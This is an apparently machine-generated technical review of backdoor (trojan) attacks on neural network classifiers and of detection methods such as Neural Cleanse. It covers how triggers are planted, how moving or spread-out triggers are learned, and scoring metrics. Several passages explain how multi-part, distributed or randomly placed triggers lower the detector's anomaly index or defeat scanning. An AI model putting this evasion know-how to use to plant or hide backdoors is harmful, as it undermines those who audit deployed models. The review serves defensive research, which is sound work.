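# Detecting Neural Network Backdoors Whose Triggers Move or Are Spread Across the Input

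## Backdoors, triggers and the two kinds of defence

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a pattern, a word or some other change to the input. Without the trigger the network works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

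Attackers can insert backdoors because few organisations build a network entirely by themselves. Most pay another company to train it, download a finished one, or gather training data from strangers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, explains that the programme concentrated on checking finished models because users can often see little or none of the training data.

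Much of the early work on defence dealt with a small patch in the same corner of every image. An attacker can also use a patch that works anywhere in the image, or a faint change to every pixel. A good score against the corner patch is weak evidence that a defence works against the other two, and published scores are hard to compare because papers use the same terms for different triggers.

### Planting a backdoor in a road-sign reader

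In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a network that finds US traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each copied sign, and changed each copy's label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on a dataset that included these poisoned copies. Only the yellow square reliably separates the mislabelled stop signs from the ordinary ones, so the network can fit both sets of labels only by learning to respond to the square.

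The resulting network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The backdoor worked slightly more often with stickers of a bomb (94.2%) and a flower (93.7%). On clean photographs, the network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without a backdoor, so a buyer who checked only the average would have had no reason to reject it. A buyer who checked each class separately might have noticed that the bomb version's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3% instead of 88.3%. Gu and his co-authors also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

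### The stamping formula

One line of arithmetic describes the pasting step. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, an early defence that searches a model for hidden triggers, give it in a general form:

x' = (1 − m)\*x + m\*p

Here x is the clean image, x' is the triggered image, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern p holds the trigger's colours, and the mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel unchanged, a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern's colour, and values in between mix the two. For example, with a mask value of 0.2, a pixel of brightness 200 under a pattern value of 100 becomes 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180.

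Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, are 32×32 pixels, so the mask has 1,024 numbers, one per pixel, and the pattern has 3,072, three colour values per pixel. Wang and colleagues measure a trigger's size by adding up the mask. A solid 3×3 square has size 9. A picture blended over the whole image at 10% strength has size 102.4, although a person might overlook it more easily than the square.

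The formula uses the same mask and pattern for every image, which limits the triggers it can express. A patch that moves needs a different mask for each position. A warp, which bends the image slightly, takes each pixel's new colour from neighbouring pixels in that particular image, so no single pattern can produce it.

### Triggers that stay put, move or spread out

A fixed trigger has the same appearance and position in every input that contains it. An example is a white 3×3 square in the bottom-right corner of a 32×32 image.

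A position-variant trigger works at many places in the input. The same white square changes the network's answer whether it is in the corner, in the middle or along the top edge. A 3×3 square fits into a 32×32 image in 900 positions, and such a trigger may work at anywhere from a handful of them to several hundred.

A position-dependent trigger works in only one place. The white square changes the network's answer when it is in the bottom-right corner, but not when it is in the middle.

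"Position-variant" and "position-dependent" backdoors are opposites, despite their similar names. Moving the trigger and measuring the attack's success again shows which kind a backdoor is. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) ran this test on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-grey square that had stayed in one corner throughout training. When they shifted the square by two or three pixels, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%.

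A fixed trigger in training does not always produce a position-dependent backdoor. Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, trained speech-command classifiers with a short tone at one point in the recording. In a large network with a layer that averages over the whole clip, the tone also worked at the other points they tried. "Fixed" therefore describes what the attacker stamps on the inputs, while "position-variant" and "position-dependent" describe how the trained network responds.

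A distributed trigger is spread across the input. One of its two forms, the multi-part trigger, consists of separate pieces. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) copied a 3×3 pattern into all four corners of the image, covering 36 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image. They used all four corners because training pipelines often flip and crop images at random, and a pattern in a single corner might vanish.

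When a trigger has several pieces, it matters whether the network needs all of them. In the face-recognition attack in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), a hat and a bow tie together activate the backdoor but either one alone does not, so a defender who tests one object at a time would never activate it.

A full-input trigger changes the whole input slightly. For example, an attacker might lay a cartoon over all 1,024 pixels of a photograph at 10% strength, too faint to hide the photograph. *ArcGen* (2025) lists similar triggers: wavy stripes across the image, a subtle warp, and a reduction in the number of colour levels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) separates "input-space" triggers, such as a yellow pad, from "feature-space" triggers, such as the style of an image, which can't be accurately described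 as a small patch.

### What papers mean by "dynamic"

Papers on backdoors use the word "dynamic" in at least three ways. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, use it for triggers whose pattern and position both change. Koffas and his co-authors use it for a single unchanging pattern that works in more than one position. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, use it for a trigger whose pattern is different for every input, so that one image's trigger fails on another image. They left Salem's attack out of their tests, partly because its triggers are not specific to each input. A defence can therefore do well against "dynamic backdoors" without being tested on a patch that moves.

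"Random location" also needs careful reading. In their experiments, Salem and colleagues place the patch at one of four possible locations, far fewer than 900. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023), the attacker picks a random location once and uses it for every triggered image, so the trigger is fixed.

A backdoor can also tolerate small movements of its trigger but still depend on the trigger's position. Two of Salem and colleagues' three methods work this way when one network has several target answers. They give each answer its own region of the image, so the patch can move within a region without changing the answer, but moving it to another region produces a different answer.

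### What each defender has to work with

A model scanner decides whether a whole model is backdoored, without seeing an input that carries the trigger. Its user has the weights, some computing power and a set of clean, correctly labelled samples, which is often small. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. The other, trigger reconstruction (also called trigger inversion), uses optimisation to search for a trigger that would activate a suspected backdoor. Both can check a model before anyone uses it. However, at least for reconstruction, the scanner has to assume something about what a trigger looks like, and an attacker can choose one that breaks the assumption.

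Input inspection checks whether a particular input carries a trigger while the model is in use. During an attack, the trigger is present in the input, but the defence may have much less access to the model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) mixes each incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. It needs only the model's output probabilities and a small clean set, while the method of Ma and colleagues also needs the signals inside the network. Input inspection can catch a trigger only once someone uses it, whereas scanning the model might have prevented it from being deployed.

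Detection rates also measure different things for the two kinds of defence. A scanner with a 95% detection rate flagged 95 of every 100 backdoored models, while an inspector with the same rate flagged 95 of every 100 triggered inputs, possibly all sent to the same model. It therefore makes little sense to compare the two rates.

### Scoring attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. Papers differ on which inputs to count. Turner and colleagues leave out images that already belong to the target class, but the definition in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) does not exclude them. With ten equally common classes, an accurate network with no backdoor would score about 10% under the second definition and close to zero under the first. For a trigger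 that moves, testers should also state which positions they tried.

The detection rate is the share of backdoored models, or of triggered inputs, that a defence flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models, or of clean inputs, that it flags. Some papers on input inspection use other names. In STRIP, the "false rejection rate" is the false-alarm rate, and the "false acceptance rate" is the share of triggered inputs that the defence does not flag, so the detection rate is 100% minus the false acceptance rate.

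A detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate next to it. Suppose three scanners each examine 100 backdoored models and 100 clean ones:

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 95% | 0.92 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 60% | 0.72 |
| C, which flags everything | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.67 |

A and B have the same detection rate, but only A's warnings deserve much trust. C is useless, even though it has the highest detection rate of the three.

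A scanner can raise a false alarm by finding a real weakness that no attacker planted. Clean networks learn shortcuts from their training data, and Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. Some of these shortcuts amount to natural triggers, which are small patterns that flip a clean model's answer.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether one counts models or answers. Wang and colleagues correctly distinguished all six of their backdoored models from the clean versions, with no false alarms by model. But in one of the backdoored models, a face recogniser with 1,283 possible answers, their method also marked 23 innocent answers as attack targets.

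F1, the last column of the table, is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct flags, FP false alarms and FN misses. F1 runs from 0 to 1, but a useless scanner can score 0.67, as scanner C shows. F1 also depends on how common backdoors are in the test, so the same scanner can get different scores. If scanner A is given 1,000 models of which only 10 are backdoored, it will catch 9 and wrongly flag about 50, and its F1 will drop from 0.92 to about 0.26.

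AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits defences that produce a suspicion score rather than a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model, or triggered input, scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike F1, AUROC does not depend on how common backdoors are or require a threshold. But using the defence does require one, and a defence with a good AUROC may not help at the false-alarm rate a user can tolerate. Suppose one clean input in ten scores higher than every triggered input, and the other nine score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.90, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 10% misses every triggered input.

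## How a network learns triggers that move or are spread out

A network learns a backdoor from examples, and the examples usually fit more than one rule. Suppose every poisoned training image has a white square in its bottom-right corner and is labeled "speed limit". The network could learn that a white square anywhere means "speed limit", or that white pixels in the bottom-right corner do. If the square moves, only the first rule still produces "speed limit". A defender searching for the trigger could therefore find hundreds of positions where the square activates the backdoor under the first rule, but only one under the second.

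### What happens when a fixed trigger moves

Networks trained on a fixed trigger mostly learn something close to the second rule. When Li and colleagues shifted their corner square by two or three pixels, its success rate fell by more than half. They also flipped the triggered images left to right, and success fell from 100% to about 1% in both networks they tested, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. The small shifts are clearer evidence about position, because a flip mirrors the square as well as moving it.

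Other studies found the same with different triggers. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), a butterfly always placed in the bottom-left corner during training worked reliably only there. In *PASTA* (2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues tried a 3×3 trigger at all 900 positions in CIFAR-10 images. Their small convolutional network responded strongly only at the exact training position. The average success rate over all positions was around 10%, which is roughly what you would expect if the network ignored the trigger, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

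A trigger's position relative to an object in the picture can also matter. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) studied wearable triggers for face recognisers and found that a black earring became less effective as it moved off the face.

### Why convolution does not solve the problem

These results may seem odd, because most image classifiers are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. If the trigger moves ten pixels to the left, the filter's response to it should move by the same amount. If a later layer keeps only the average or maximum response, that layer's output should not depend on where the trigger was.

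*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) showed that this reasoning fails at the edges of the image. Kayhan and van Gemert placed identical image patches in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner and trained a network to report which corner it was. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5×5 filter, followed by a global maximum. If the reasoning held, the network could only have guessed, but it got every answer right.

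The filter can do this because it treats edge pixels differently from other pixels. In one dimension, a filter five pixels wide covers an interior pixel from five different positions. If the filter's centre has to stay inside the image, it covers the outermost pixel from only three, because the network discards responses that would land outside it. A filter can therefore learn to respond to a pattern everywhere except near one edge, so its response carries some information about the pattern's position.

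Deeper networks carry this information inwards, because each layer combines neighbouring responses from the previous layer. Kayhan and van Gemert found that ResNet-18, a common medium-sized network, could still tell the two corners apart when they added a border 128 pixels wide. By comparison, no pixel in a standard 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from an edge. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) also cites evidence that the usual zero border around an image lets networks encode absolute position, even when they average over the whole image at the end.

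Many networks can also learn a trigger's position more directly. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position in the grid of responses it receives, so it can give the bottom-right corner a large weight. Convolution makes it easy for a network to recognise a trigger anywhere, but training with a fixed trigger does not favour this over recognising the trigger in only one place.

### What global average pooling changes

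Global average pooling replaces each filter's grid of responses with the grid's average, so a strong response counts equally wherever it occurs. Koffas and colleagues tested whether this averaging alone would turn a fixed trigger into a position-variant one. They trained pairs of similar networks, one with the averaging layer and one without, and moved the trigger between the beginning, middle and end of the input (for images, two corners and the middle).

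The effect was clearest in the large speech-command network, where averaging let a short tone work in all three places. Without averaging, the tone worked only where it had been placed during training. A small network with averaging did not learn the backdoor on the 30-command version of the task, even with the tone in its original place. One reason may be that a short tone changes only a few of the numbers being averaged.

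In text, the trigger was a five-word phrase inserted into film reviews. In one network, which kept only the strongest response to any short phrase, the trigger's position hardly mattered, with or without averaging. In two other networks, averaging made the trigger about equally effective in every position, but its success rate never exceeded 65%. The rate rose to as much as 85% when the researchers kept training after performance on held-out reviews had stopped improving.

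In images, global average pooling barely helped the trigger work in new positions. The trigger, an 8×8 square, succeeded at least 90% of the time in its training position but at most about 33% of the time elsewhere. Koffas and his co-authors suggest that the convolutional layers had already discarded the spatial information. Given Kayhan and van Gemert's work, it seems more likely that the earlier layers had already mixed position into their responses, so averaging came too late to remove it. Li and colleagues found that the backdoor in ResNet-34, which also ends in global average pooling, was just as sensitive to flipping as the one in VGG-19.

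Koffas and his co-authors call the effect very rare. A defender therefore can't tell from the presence or absence of an averaging layer whether a backdoor in the network is position-variant.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly passes information between them, so any patch can influence the answer directly. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one on 224×224 images with a patch-sized trigger, always in the centre, and then tested the trigger in all 196 patches. Their attack's success rate averaged 99.30% when they replaced the underlying pixels with the trigger and 79.76% when they added a fainter trigger to those pixels.

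The faint trigger still depended somewhat on position. It failed in the four corners, and when it had been in the top-left patch during training, it worked well only in that patch's row and column. Making the added pattern eight times stronger raised average success from 67.01% to 98.89%.

These figures do not hold for every patch trigger on a transformer. Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues test a BadNets-style patch on four datasets. It succeeds at least 97.77% of the time in its training position, but its average success rate over all positions is between 1.17% and 14.54%. They don't explain why the two experiments differ. A transformer can evidently learn a trigger in one position and respond to it in others, but whether it does so depends on the trigger and the training.

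*SFIBA* (2025) argues theoretically that an invisible trigger stops working when moved to a place that does not overlap its original one. The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation of how networks train. The conclusion agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that fainter triggers spread less, although even their faintest trigger worked in most patches of the transformer.

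### Varying the trigger's place in training

If the trigger appears in different places in the poisoned images, the rule "white pixels in the bottom-right corner" no longer fits them all. The network has to learn a rule that covers all of those places.

Li and colleagues trained a network to respond to a moved trigger by randomly flipping the poisoned images, shrinking them by up to four pixels and padding them back to full size. The trigger, a square in the corner, then succeeded 100% of the time on flipped and shrunken test images, compared with between 0.8% and 22.7% for the ordinary backdoor. But the test used the same kinds of change as the training, and shrinking an image by four pixels moves the trigger only slightly, so the result shows that the backdoor tolerates flips and small shifts, not that it works anywhere in the image.

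Salem and colleagues instead choose a set of allowed locations and place the patch at one of them at random each time. Their three attacks differ in where the pattern comes from:

- Random Backdoor fills the patch with new random values every time.
- The Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) is a second network that produces the patches. It trains together with the backdoored classifier, so each adapts to the other.
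- The conditional version, c-BaN, also receives the answer the attacker wants and produces a patch for that answer. Patches for different answers can then share locations.

With four allowed locations, all three attacks succeeded almost every time. The network may have learned to recognise the patch in general, or it may have learned four separate rules, one for each location. Salem and colleagues' results can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they tested the patch at the locations used in training, where both would give a perfect score. The difference matters to a defender because each of four separate rules would behave like a small fixed-trigger backdoor.

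They also varied the number of trigger locations, using c-BaN. With either 8 or 16 locations on CIFAR-10, the network still classified 92% of clean images correctly and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, were similar. They report that performance on both clean and triggered images "drops significantly" when every location is allowed, but they give no figures.

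This limit probably has as much to do with c-BaN as with position. The network in that experiment had to detect a patch anywhere in the image and also determine from its pattern which answer to give. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) set an easier task, with one small black square and one target disease in chest X-rays. They placed the square at random positions across the image, and its success rate ranged from 96.3% to 99.4% over the course of training.

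The way successes are counted makes the attack look more effective than it is. An image counts as a success if the network gives the target disease a probability of at least 0.6, and a control without the backdoor reached 57.4% by that standard. With a threshold of 0.9, the control reached only 26.8%, while the randomly placed square still scored between 90.2% and 99.1%. A trigger can therefore work almost anywhere in the image, at least when the attacker can poison 40% of the training images, as in this experiment.

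Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report much worse results for moving triggers in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*. They ran an older attack, RobNet, with eight possible trigger locations. It succeeded 51.27% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.28% on Belgian traffic signs. But they poisoned only about 5% of the images, and the traffic-sign network also lost 46 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. That looks more like a failed training run than a measurement of how hard it is to learn a trigger with eight locations.

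### How often networks learn a randomly placed trigger

Most of these studies report a few networks each, but Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020), in *The TrojAI Software Framework*, trained 2,160 small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a trigger meant to make the network read a 4 as a 5. They varied the trigger's shape, placement and rotation, the share of poisoned data and the batch size, and trained 15 networks for each combination. They counted a network as properly backdoored if it was at least 95% accurate on both clean and triggered images.

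The table gives their results for one of the two triggers, a small shape like a reversed Greek lambda, added together across rotations and batch sizes.

| Share of data poisoned | Fixed place: networks that passed | Random place: networks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 of 90 | 84 of 90 |
| 40% | 80 of 90 | 11 of 90 |

At 5% poisoning, random placement made little difference, but at 40% it made most of the networks fail. This is surprising because more poisoned examples should make a trigger easier to learn. The effect was weaker for the other trigger, a random black-and-white rectangle. All 90 randomly placed versions passed at 5%, and about half passed at 40%.

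The pass mark combines two requirements, so a network could fail because it didn't learn the trigger or because it misclassified clean digits. So many 4s were labelled as 5s that some networks may have started to classify ordinary 4s as 5s too. Karra and colleagues don't report how many networks failed for each reason. Their counts show that random placement makes training a backdoor less reliable, so anyone who builds a test set for defences should check that each network learned its trigger. Otherwise a scanner may be marked down for missing a backdoor that the network barely learned.

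### How weak changes add up

A full-input trigger may change each pixel too little for anyone to notice, yet the network responds to it reliably. Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain this with a very simple detector. Their trigger is a random pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each colour value in the image. The attacker adds a small amount m to the values with a plus and subtracts m from those with a minus.

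The detector multiplies each colour value by +1 or −1 according to the same pattern, then adds up the results. This is a dot product, the basic operation of a neural network. In a clean image, the pattern is unrelated to the picture, so the positive and negative terms roughly cancel. In a triggered image, every value adds an extra m to the total, because the trigger raises the values that are multiplied by +1 and lowers those multiplied by −1. If the image has M values, the total rises by m × M.

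The clean total is not exactly zero, and it varies from image to image. If the colour values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255, its standard deviation is √(M × C), where C is the average squared colour value, about 21,675. The trigger's contribution thus grows in proportion to M, while the variation it has to stand out from grows only with the square root of M. With the detector's threshold halfway between the clean and triggered averages, the success rate is

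Φ( (m / 2) × √(M / C) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a trigger that changes each by m = 16 adds 49,152 to the total. The standard deviation is about 8,160. The threshold, 24,576, is three standard deviations from the averages for both clean and triggered images, so the detector catches about 99.9% of triggered images. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values, so a change one-seventh as large, about 2.3 out of 255, works equally well.

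The trigger also worked better on larger images in the experiments. With m = 3, ResNet-18 responded to it 92.08% of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 97.25% and 98.70% of the time on 224×224 traffic signs, depending on the random pattern. The formula matches these figures only roughly, predicting more than 99.9% for the traffic signs but only about 71% for CIFAR-10. The network may do better than the formula predicts on the small images because neighbouring pixels in real photographs are similar, so a network can compare them to cancel out most of the picture. The formula treats the picture as pure noise. It is better read as an explanation of why larger images help than as a lower bound on m, which is how Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe it.

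### Does the network need the whole trigger?

The simple detector needs most of the trigger, but any large part will do, so no individual pixel is essential. If someone restores part of the 32×32 image to its original colours and three-quarters of the trigger remains, the total is still above the threshold about 93% of the time. That falls to 50% with half the trigger left and to about 7% with a quarter left.

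Li and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the brightness of their corner square. The attack succeeded much less often when the square was dimmer and about as often when it was brighter, as one would expect if the network adds up evidence and compares it with a threshold.

Some full-input triggers, however, differ from one part of the image to another. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compared the signals inside backdoored transformers for clean and triggered versions of the same images. One of their triggers was a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole image. Each patch contains a different piece of the cartoon, so the network has to detect different features in different places, and it combines this evidence only in later layers.

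A warp or a reduction in the number of colour levels leaves a similar trace in every patch. The signal from these triggers passed through fewer layers before reaching the part of the network that collects information for the final answer. Karayalçin and his co-authors conclude that the network can detect such a trigger in each patch separately. If so, a trigger in only some of the patches might be enough to activate the backdoor, but they did not test this by removing it from the others.

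The training examples determine whether a network responds to single parts of a multi-part trigger or only to the whole. If the poisoned images always contain both a hat and a bow tie, the network may respond to either one, or only to the two together. Adding correctly labelled pictures of people wearing just one of them prevents it from responding to either alone. When Li and colleagues flipped images carrying the four-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues, the attack's success rate in VGG-19 stayed at about 96%, because the flipped arrangement looks the same as the original. Shrinking the images by four pixels cut the rate to 3.7%, so the trigger still depended on its position despite having four copies.

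A defender who searches a network for its trigger may find one very different from the attacker's. The simple detector responds only to the total of the 3,072 values, so raising a quarter of them by 64 has the same effect as raising all of them by 16. A search weighted toward small triggers would tend to find the stronger, more compact version.

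## Reconstructing a trigger with one mask and one pattern

Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) searches a model for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the basis of most later reconstruction methods, including ABS, K-Arm and TABOR.

To flag a model, Neural Cleanse only has to find the trigger in one of the places where it works. A trigger that moves does need a different mask for each position, and Salem and colleagues give this as one reason why the method failed on their models. Experiments are needed to tell whether movement makes the trigger harder to find, but the available ones change much else besides its position.

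### The search and the size test

Suppose a planted 3×3 square makes a network label any road sign "speed limit". Changing nine pixels is then enough to put every image in that class. Reaching a class without a backdoor usually takes a much larger change, because one mask and one pattern have to make stop signs, warning signs and all other signs look like that class. A class is therefore suspicious if an unusually small change is enough to reach it.

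To find such a class, Wang and colleagues take each possible answer t in turn and look for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

loss(t, f(x')) + λ × (sum of the mask)

over a set of clean images. Here x' is the image stamped with m and p, and f(x') is the network's prediction for it. The loss is close to zero when the network gives answer t a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The number λ sets how heavily the trigger's size counts against its success.

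The search works much like training, except that the network's weights stay fixed while the mask and pattern change:

1. Stamp the current mask and pattern onto some clean images and run the network.
2. Calculate how a small change to each number in the mask and pattern would alter the total.
3. Change every number slightly in the direction that lowers the total.
4. Repeat, adjusting λ so that the trigger still changes the answer on more than 99% of the images.

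This gives one mask size per class. For the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the searches for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes as a comparison.

The last step is to decide whether any mask is abnormally small. The method takes the median of the mask sizes and measures how far each size is from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

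index = (distance from the median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives their standard deviation. One or two extreme values barely affect the MAD. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it ignores unusually large masks.

### A worked example

A hypothetical model has ten classes, one of them backdoored. The masks for the nine clean classes have sizes 44, 46, 48 and so on up to 60. The trigger is a 3×3 square and the search finds it exactly, so the mask for the backdoored class has size 9.

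The median of the ten sizes is 51. The backdoored class is 42 away from it, and the clean classes are 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 away. The median of these ten distances is 5, so the backdoored class has an index of 42 / (1.4826 × 5) = 5.67, far above the threshold.

Now suppose the attacker uses a multi-part trigger made of several 3×3 squares, and the network responds only when all of them are present. The median and the MAD stay the same, but the index falls quickly:

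| Trigger | Mask size | Anomaly index | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 3×3 square | 9 | 5.67 | Yes |
| Four 3×3 squares | 36 | 2.02 | Only just |
| Five 3×3 squares | 45 | 0.81 | No |

The search reconstructs the trigger perfectly in all three cases. With five squares, though, one of the clean classes has a mask of 44, which is smaller than the backdoored class's mask. If the network responded to any one of the squares alone, the search could drop the other four, and the index would be 5.67 again.

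Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they enlarged a white square on 32×32 pictures of German traffic signs. Once the square was bigger than 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit depends on the size of the clean masks, which tend to be larger when a network has more classes. The method could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face recogniser, compared with 18% in a ten-digit classifier.

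The test also fails if too many classes have backdoors. If four of the ten classes have masks of size 9 and the other six have masks of size 50 to 60, the four still get an index of 3.54. If five have masks of size 9 and the other five have masks of size 52 to 60, their index drops to 0.67 because small masks are no longer unusual.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that a two-class model always gets an index of 0.67. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it and the MAD equals that distance. The index is therefore 1/1.4826 whatever the sizes are. This means Neural Cleanse can never flag a two-class model, such as one that sorts reviews into positive and negative.

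### What changes when the trigger moves

The size test does not depend on the trigger's position, because a 3×3 square has a mask of size 9 wherever it is placed. If the square works at all 900 positions in a 32×32 image, 900 masks of size 9 would work, and the search needs to find only one of them. The backdoored class would then score 5.67, the same as with a fixed trigger.

If movement defeats Neural Cleanse, it must therefore do so by making the search return a large mask even though a small one exists. There are reasons to think movement makes the search harder, and others to think it makes the search easier.

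With a fixed trigger, only changes in one part of the image help, so the search keeps strengthening the mask there. If the trigger is position-variant, changes in many places might each help a little, and the search may strengthen several at once. Two half-strength squares add up to the same mask size as one full-strength square, but the network may not respond to either. The search then has to fade one out while strengthening the other, which it may not be able to do through a series of small improvements.

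On the other hand, it is easier to find one of 900 solutions than to find the only one. Some networks also add up evidence from the whole image. In those networks, several faint squares could have a combined effect that the search can then strengthen.

Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network to respond to a white 4×4 square in any of nine places: the four corners, the four edges and the centre. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in each place. A single run of Neural Cleanse found the square in one of these places, which is enough to detect the backdoor.

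To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues stamped the reconstructed trigger on some correctly labelled images and briefly retrained the network on them, so that it would learn to ignore the trigger. They needed three rounds of searching and retraining to bring the trigger's success rate below 5% in all nine places. A trigger that works in many places may therefore be harder to remove than to detect.

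The search can also find a trigger where the attacker never put one. When Wang and colleagues backdoored four networks with a white square in one corner, the reconstructed trigger appeared in that corner. But in two face recognisers from another group, whose attack uses triggers designed to excite particular neurons, the reconstructed triggers appeared in different places from the originals and were much smaller. One had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original.

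These results support the idea that the method can work even when the trigger moves. But the trigger moved among only nine places, far fewer than the 841 where a 4×4 square fits, and the network may have learned nine separate fixed triggers.

### Random placement in the TrojAI framework study

In a larger test, Karra and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their 2,160 digit-reading networks but counted detections only among networks that met their 95% accuracy requirement. On average, Neural Cleanse flagged 19.61% of the networks with a fixed trigger and 14.13% of those with a randomly placed one.

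The 14.13% must cover both triggers, although Karra and colleagues describe it as the result for the reversed lambda alone. They also report averages of 20.59% for the lambda and 13.16% for the random black-and-white rectangle, with fixed and random placement combined. The midpoint of those two figures is 16.87%, the same as the midpoint of 19.61% and 14.13%. That makes sense if both pairs divide up the same set of networks, once by trigger and once by placement.

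The averages have another problem. Karra and colleagues worked out a detection rate for each combination of settings and then averaged the rates, so a combination with one qualifying network counts as much as one with 15. In one combination with random placement, a single network qualified and Neural Cleanse flagged it, giving a detection rate of 100%. Counting every network equally gives a wider gap between fixed and random placement:

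| Trigger | Fixed place: networks flagged | Random place: networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed lambda | about 24% | about 12% |
| Random rectangle | about 15% | about 10% |
| Both | about 20% | about 11% |

Even these figures are not directly comparable, because random placement often failed when the attacker poisoned a large share of the data. Most of the randomly placed triggers in the table therefore come from lightly poisoned networks. Comparing networks with the same share of poisoned data is fairer. At 5%, nearly every network qualified, and Neural Cleanse flagged 15 of the 90 with a fixed lambda but only 2 of the 84 with a randomly placed one. At 30%, it flagged networks with a randomly placed lambda more often, 11 of 38 compared with 19 of 88 for the fixed one, but the group of 38 is small and includes only networks that learned the trigger well.

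The type of backdoor probably explains much of the low detection rates. Karra and colleagues' trigger only had to turn a 4 into a 5, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that changes the answer for images of every class. The network was not trained to classify a 7 with the trigger as a 5, so a small trigger that works on all digits may not exist.

Wang and colleagues have a version of Neural Cleanse for such backdoors, which searches for a separate trigger for each pair of original and target classes. It worked on the one digit-reading network they tried. For ten digits it needs 90 searches instead of ten, and Karra and colleagues do not mention using it. This problem affects both fixed and random triggers, so it may not explain the gap between them. But it makes 19.61% a poor estimate of how well Neural Cleanse detects the backdoors it was designed for.

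Karra and colleagues also don't report a false-alarm rate, which could be high with a threshold of 2. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance that its mask would be far enough below the median size for the method to flag it. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, which is higher than the 19.61% detection rate for fixed triggers.

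The real false-alarm rate was probably lower. None of the six clean models that Wang and colleagues tested reached an index of 2. Among Karra and colleagues' own networks, 2 of 84 were flagged, which suggests that false alarms were rare at 5% poisoning. If so, the 15 flagged out of 90 were mostly real detections, and random placement made the lambda harder to find in those networks. Confirming this would require running the same test on clean networks and on networks with backdoors that affect every digit.

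### Neural Cleanse and ABS on Salem and colleagues' models

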